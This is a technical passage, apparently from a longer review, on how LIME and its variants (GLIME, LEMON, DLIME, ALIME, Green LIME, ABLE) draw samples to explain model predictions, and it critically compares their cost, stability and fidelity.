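Queries also take time and compute, and Knab and colleagues list running time among LIME's five recurring problems. LIME sends 5,000 queries by default. For a question about a 2,000-word report, each sample contains about half the words on average, so a run sends about five million words to the model. At one second per query, running the queries in sequence takes 83 minutes.

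Sentences are more practical units to delete than words. If a report has 600 distinct words, the expected number of samples that lack only one given word is 0.014. If LIME deletes whole sentences instead, the expected number that lack only one given sentence is 0.5 for a report of 100 sentences and 12.5 for a passage of 20. Deleting whole sentences also keeps the grammar intact, although a later sentence may refer to a deleted one. The user should exclude the instruction from the deletions, because a copy without "Answer yes or no" gives the model a different task, and its answer isn't comparable with the others. Words also don't always match the units that language models process, because the models often split a word into several tokens. Lopardo and colleagues leave the effect of this on LIME to future work.

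A large language model may cope with missing words better than the BERT classifiers did, so its answers to fragments would be less erratic. It may also infer a missing word from the rest, as BERT did with "hot air balloons". LIME would then give the word a small coefficient even if the answer depends on the information it carries. Before a full run, a user can repeat the comparison by Pham and colleagues on a few dozen texts with known answers. If accuracy collapses on LIME's fragments but holds when only one sentence is missing, deleting each sentence once takes less computation and addresses the user's question more directly.

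## Are there better ways to draw the samples?

For tabular data, LIME draws each column's value separately, so a sample can combine values that never occur together. Suppose a lender's data include age, with quartiles of 18–30, 30–40, 40–52 and 52–70, and years in work, with quartiles of 0–6, 6–16, 16–28 and 28–50. Suppose also that nobody starts work before 16. LIME picks one quartile for each column at random, which gives 16 equally likely combinations. Three are impossible: ages 18–30 with 16–28 years in work, ages 18–30 with 28–50 years, and ages 30–40 with 28–50 years. So on average, about 940 of 5,000 samples describe applicants who can't exist.

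These samples can distort the explanation. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.90 to those three combinations, where it had no training data, and 0.40 to everything else. For a 24-year-old who has worked for two years, LIME with its default kernel width gives age a coefficient of +0.18 and years in work a coefficient of −0.15. Both should be zero, because no realistic change to either value would affect the score.

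The original plan for LIME was to perturb real data and stay close to its distribution, as Gruber explains in *LIME and Sampling*. The R and Python software instead estimates each column's distribution separately, which loses the relations between columns. Gruber expected this to cause problems but found none in his tests. He attributes that to the models he used, most of which behave moderately where data are sparse. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) points out that someone can also exploit unrealistic samples to hide a model's bias.

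Drawing columns separately makes their effects easier to distinguish in the regression. If the samples of two columns had a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each coefficient would be about ten times as high as with uncorrelated samples (1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10). A sampler that preserves such a correlation therefore needs about ten times as many queries for the same precision.

### What stands in for a removed feature

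LIME can't remove part of an image without putting something in its place. By default, the software fills a patch with the patch's own average colour. A patch of clear blue sky then looks almost the same after it is replaced and gets a coefficient near zero, even if the model relies on the blue. If the replacement is black, the sky may get a large coefficient, while a patch that was already black gets one near zero.

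Tan, Tian and Li (2023) tested six replacement colours for patches in *GLIME*: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the patch's average colour. For the single most important patch, the Jaccard index between explanations with different replacements stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. Some of that disagreement is probably sampling noise, because repeated runs of LIME also disagreed considerably in the paper's main experiment.

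For tables, the training data supply the replacement values. In the earlier example of a model that divides age by 100, a 45-year-old gets a coefficient of +0.04. This is the average score in the applicant's age range (0.44) minus the average in the other three (0.40). If the average age in the oldest group were 80 instead of 61, the coefficient would be −0.02, even with the same model and applicant. More samples don't help with either problem, because the coefficient is a comparison and the user has to decide what to compare with.

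### Drawing nearby samples directly

LIME also spends queries on distant samples and then gives them little weight. It could draw samples in proportion to their weights from the start. If P is the distribution LIME draws from and π is the kernel, define a new distribution

Q(z′) = π(z′) P(z′) / Z

where Z is the average weight under P. Then

E_P[π(z′) (f(z) − g(z′))²] = Z · E_Q[(f(z) − g(z′))²]

The subscript shows which distribution the average is taken over. Z doesn't depend on the surrogate g, so the same g minimises both sides, provided the ridge penalty is rescaled to match. Both schemes therefore give the same explanation with unlimited samples, but drawing from Q gives a less noisy one when samples are limited, because every query gets full weight.

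For the five-word review, LIME is equally likely to delete one, two, three, four or five words. It could instead sample in proportion to the weights, deleting one word in 46% of samples, two in 33%, three in 17% and four in 4%, and then drop the weights. This would raise the effective sample size from about 2,900 to 5,000 and reduce the noise by roughly a quarter without requiring more samples.

Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial. (G-LIME and gLIME are different methods.) For images, LIME keeps or removes each patch with equal probability, and the kernel Tan and colleagues use gives a sample with m missing patches the weight exp(−m/σ²). Direct sampling removes each patch independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)). The table shows how many of 5,000 randomly drawn samples effectively count after LIME reweights them, calculated from these formulas for an image with 40 patches.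 With direct sampling, all 5,000 count at every width.

| Width σ | Patches missing, weighted average | Effective number with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.6 | about 4,920 |
| 2 | 17.5 | about 2,700 |
| 1 | 10.8 | about 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | about 1 |

At σ = 1, one direct sample is worth about 2,300 reweighted ones, and that ratio grows exponentially with the number of patches.

Tan and colleagues also proved how many samples are enough. For the d coefficients to be within a distance ε of their limit with probability 1 − δ, LIME needs at most a constant times

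d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε²

and GLIME-Binomial at most a constant times

d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε²

With 40 patches, the factor 2^(8d) alone is about 10⁹⁶. Each bound gives a number of samples that is sufficient but may be more than necessary, so the gap between them doesn't prove that LIME needs that many more. The effective sample sizes are better evidence for the advantage.

The main experiment used 100 ImageNet photographs, the neural network ResNet18 and ten random seeds per image. At σ = 0.25, LIME's top 20 patches had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial was stable after 200 to 400 samples.

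This overstates the problem for people who use the software's defaults. The default width for images is 0.25, but it is paired with cosine distance, which gives an image missing half its patches a weight of 0.50. Tan and colleagues used the same width with Euclidean distance, which gives an image missing a single patch a weight of e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth, so LIME has almost nothing to fit except the original.

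GLIME-Binomial's success at this width is doubtful too. By its own formula, it removes a given patch about once in nine million draws. A run of 1,024 samples of a 40-patch image would then have less than a 1% chance of containing even one altered image. If the code follows the formula, the runs agree because they all fit the same unaltered photograph. The agreement falls as the width grows and the samples start to differ:

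| Width σ | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss | ALIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.910 | 0.640 |

These are Jaccard indices for the top 20 patches with 1,024 samples. A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds normally distributed noise to the input instead of removing patches. It therefore needs no replacement colour, and its agreement hardly depends on the width. But it estimates the effect of noise, not the effect of removing patches, as LIME does. If a classifier gives "guitar" a probability of 99.99%, slight noise may not change the score, while removing the guitar's neck might halve it. A user who wants to know what the neck contributes needs the result from removing it.

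Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 5, with ten participants in each of two tests. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 to LIME's 2.96. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 to LIME's 2.33. Neither rating measures whether the explanation describes the model correctly.

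On tables, direct sampling should make little difference at the default width, because the weights are already nearly equal. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) found this in *ABLE*, a paper on a rival method, when they compared explainers on six tabular datasets with three neural networks each. LIME and GLIME had the same average R², 0.502. When they added slight noise to an input and explained it again, the Jaccard index for the top five features was 0.878 for LIME and 0.903 for GLIME.

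Direct sampling would matter much more with a narrow kernel. To get samples that match a 30-column row in half its columns on average, LIME could draw each column's original quartile half the time. Reweighting would need about 28 million queries to do as well as 5,000 of these direct samples.

LEMON, the source of HF-LIME's sampling, also draws nearby points directly, but for numerical columns without ranges. It picks a random direction from the input, then a distance. The probability of a distance r is proportional to the kernel at r times r^(d−1), where r^(d−1) accounts for there being more room farther from the centre. LEMON discards the small outermost part of the distribution so that every sample lies within a fixed radius.

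Unlike GLIME-Binomial, LEMON changes the target. Without ranges, LIME draws from a normal distribution centred on the average of the training data, so its weighted samples lean towards that average. For example, suppose a table has 32 columns, the kernel has the default width of 4.24 standard deviations, and the input is 2 standard deviations above average in one column. By the formula in the section on kernel width, LIME's weighted samples in that column average 0.1 and have a spread of 0.97, much like the training data. LEMON's samples average 2 and have a spread of 4.24, so most of them lie far outside the data.

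This probably explains the strange errors close to 1 in the experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, who scored LIME on points drawn with LEMON's sampling method. At a width of 0.1 the two neighbourhoods nearly coincide, so LEMON's lower error there is fair evidence that it samples better.

### Real cases and learned models of the data

DLIME avoids impossible combinations by using the training data as its samples. It groups the training cases by hierarchical clustering, finds the cluster that contains the input's nearest neighbour, and fits a linear model to the black-box predictions for the cases in that cluster. No step is random, so repeated runs give the same explanation.

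DLIME's drawback is that the number of nearby cases is fixed. If it divided the 569 cases of the breast cancer data into ten equal clusters, each would have about 57 cases to estimate 31 coefficients, including the intercept. A patient with unusual values might belong to a cluster of 12 cases, where many sets of coefficients fit equally well, or might be far from every case in the cluster. The regression also can't separate the effects of columns that are correlated in the real data. Tan and colleagues likewise warn that DLIME's explanations may be poor local approximations.

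Deterministic explanations can still be sensitive to small changes in the input. If two almost identical patients fall on opposite sides of a border between clusters, their explanations are fitted to different groups of people. Ordinary LIME has a similar problem when two applicants fall on opposite sides of a border between age ranges.

A learned model of the data can supply as many samples as the user wants. The simplest kind models one column at a time. In Gruber's tests on the Boston housing data, smooth density estimates gave more stable coefficients than the R software's default ranges. The two sets of coefficients are not fully comparable, because those from the ranges measure the effect of being inside a range, while those from the density estimates measure the effect of a change in value. Modeling each column separately also still allows impossible combinations of values.

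ALIME trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. A sample's weight falls exponentially with the distance between its compressed version and that of the original input. Two photographs that differ in many pixels but show the same scene can then count as close. Tan and colleagues found that ALIME was more stable than LIME but less stable than GLIME, though at σ = 5 its score of 0.640 nearly matched GLIME-Binomial's 0.661. They suggest that samples far from the input still get very small weights, which is the problem that direct sampling removes.

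Knab and colleagues list several related methods. GMM-LIME draws samples from a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the data, and MeLIME offers a choice of generators, including density estimates and a type of autoencoder. The language models that fill gaps in text work the same way for words. All these methods need training data, and their samples are only as realistic as the learned model.

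CALIME infers which columns affect which others, then draws samples that follow those relations. In Khadka and colleagues' comparison, its average R² was 0.612, against 0.502 for LIME. It beat LIME with all three networks on the breast cancer, mushroom and land cover datasets, but with none of them on the credit, income or car datasets. Its explanations were far less repeatable, with a Jaccard index of 0.435 against LIME's 0.878, and each took 52 to 65 seconds instead of 0.1 to 0.2.

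Correlated features may cause some of that instability. The breast cancer table records the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei. If a sampler makes these rise and fall together, the regression can assign the weight to any one of them, and a small change in the samples can replace one with another in the top five features.

### Choosing queries instead of drawing them

Green LIME replaces random draws with samples chosen by optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that selects the measurements expected to be most informative. Stadler and colleagues are concerned about how much computation the queries take. If a service has to explain every prediction immediately, using 5,000 samples per explanation means running the model about 5,000 times as often.

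For a single numerical feature, a sample very close to the input gives little information about the slope, since a small change in the feature produces only a small change in the output. A very distant sample has almost no weight. The most useful distance lies between these extremes, and the plan puts one point at that distance on each side of the input. The general rule, D-optimality, minimises the determinant of the matrix that describes the coefficients' errors, which roughly means making the coefficients' joint uncertainty as small as possible. One example plan for two features has four points, each with a kernel weight of about one eighth. Green LIME then scatters any remaining queries close to these points and adds the input itself.

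Stadler and colleagues tested Green LIME only on the one-feature polynomial from the *OptiLIME* paper, at 11 points with 100 runs each and ten queries per run. They measured the squared error between surrogate and model, weighted by the kernel. Green LIME's error was lower at ten of the 11 points, by a median of about 3% and at most 21%. At the remaining point, on the edge of the data, it was 35% higher.

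Their second measure is the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the model's. With one feature, the surrogate is a straight line, so the correlation depends only on whether the line rises or falls, not on how steeply. At the sixth point, the average correlation was 0.39 for LIME and 0.96 for Green LIME. If Green LIME's slope always had the right sign, these averages imply that LIME's had the wrong sign in about 30% of runs. The kernel width there was 0.01, so most of LIME's ten random samples had practically no weight.

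The saving depends on knowing the kernel width in advance. Stadler and colleagues took their widths from the OptiLIME procedure, which runs LIME many times, and they acknowledge that this would be impractical with a model that needs a lot of computation. Concentrating the queries also means that R² no longer warns of a poor linear explanation. It may be high even then, because a line can pass close to two clusters of points however much the model bends between them.

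ABLE, a method from Khadka and colleagues, uses points near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. LIME's samples around a confidently classified input may all have the same class. ABLE adds small random noise to the input to create 150 neighbours. From each neighbour, it searches for the smallest change that flips the predicted class, then from that new point for the smallest change that flips it back. These two new points lie close to the boundary, on opposite sides. A logistic regression fitted to all 300 points approximates that part of the boundary, and its coefficients form the explanation.

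Three of ABLE's four versions use the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. They need access to the model's internals, so they give up LIME's main advantage. The fourth, ABLE_HSJ, only sends queries. These are the averages over the 18 combinations of dataset and network:

| Method | R² | Jaccard, top 5 | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
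| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.2 |
| ABLE_FGSM (gradients) | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| ABLE_PGD (gradients) | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| ABLE_HSJ (queries only) | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1 to 4.1 |

The version of ABLE that doesn't need access to the model's internals is no more stable than GLIME. The large gap in R² is hard to interpret because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own neighbourhood. They scaled each column to a standard deviation of 1, and ABLE's test points lay within 0.2 of the input on that scale. LIME's typically differ from the input by about one standard deviation in every column. Almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a region as small as ABLE's.

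ABLE's scores are also surprisingly high. Far from the boundary, a network's probability may barely change within such a small region. A good R² there requires the regression to reproduce these tiny changes, even though it was trained only on which side of a distant boundary each point was on.

ABLE also produces unrealistic samples. Khadka and colleagues turned categories into numbers, so a search for the boundary can move a mushroom's colour from category 3 to category 3.4, which doesn't correspond to any colour. Their count of 300 queries for the fastest version includes only the points that train the surrogate, not the further model evaluations needed to find them.

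Even if ABLE mapped the nearest decision boundary perfectly, it would explain something different from LIME's coefficients. For a rejected loan applicant, ABLE indicates which changes would most directly reverse the decision. A large debt that lowers the score across the whole region may matter less at that boundary than income does.

### How good is the evidence for these methods?

The table collects the results. The LEMON figure comes from the comparison by Shrestha and colleagues.

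| Method | Where the samples come from | Tested on | Result against LIME | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME-Binomial | LIME's own distribution, already weighted | ImageNet photographs | Jaccard 0.998 against about 0.4 at σ = 0.25 | No extra queries |
| LEMON | A ball around the input | Five tables | RMSE 47% lower on average | No extra queries, but numerical columns only |
| DLIME | Training cases in one cluster | Health-care tables | Identical reruns by design | Needs dense training data |
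| ALIME | Samples weighted by an autoencoder | ImageNet photographs | Jaccard 0.803 against about 0.4 at σ = 0.25 | Training an autoencoder |
| Green LIME | A few optimised points | One polynomial | Lower error at 10 of 11 points | Optimisation and a known kernel width |
| ABLE | Pairs across the decision boundary | Six tables | R² 0.83 to 0.91 against 0.50 | Gradients or longer searches |

No two rows of the table can be ranked with confidence, because their datasets, measures and neighbourhoods differ. The survey by Knab and colleagues suggests that this is typical. It classifies 48 LIME variants by the problems they target, and some target more than one. Of these, 23 target fidelity, 20 stability, 13 ease of interpretation, 11 locality and only three running time. About two thirds of the variants change how LIME generates its samples.

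Knab and colleagues found that many researchers compare a new variant only with standard LIME and choose measures that confirm the improvement they claim. Those who include other variants often use S-LIME or BayLIME because the code is available. Availability may therefore influence the choice of baseline more than which method is best.

Repeatability is especially easy to achieve. A program that always named the first five columns of a table would get a perfect Jaccard index without querying the model. DLIME gets a perfect score between reruns in the same way, whether its cluster has 300 cases or 12, and GLIME-Binomial's best score probably comes from samples that contain no information. A stability figure is of little use without a fidelity figure for the same explanations, and fidelity has to be measured on points that every method shares.

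A comparison of two methods is slightly better evidence when it comes from a paper proposing a third. Khadka and colleagues proposed ABLE and had no obvious stake in whether GLIME beat LIME, so their finding that GLIME and LIME had equal fidelity is more credible than their finding that ABLE did better. The comparison of LIME with S-LIME in *ITL-LIME* is useful for the same reason. These results still depend on each paper's choice of data and neighbourhood.

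A user can run a more relevant test on a single model by listing realistic changes to the input, such as a lower debt on a loan application or one blurred object in a photograph. The user records the black-box model's score for perhaps 200 of these, gives each explainer the same number of queries, and compares the surrogates' errors on the 200 cases. This works only for surrogates that can process the same altered inputs and predict the same score. Repeating the test with a few seeds shows whether the differences between methods are larger than the differences between runs.
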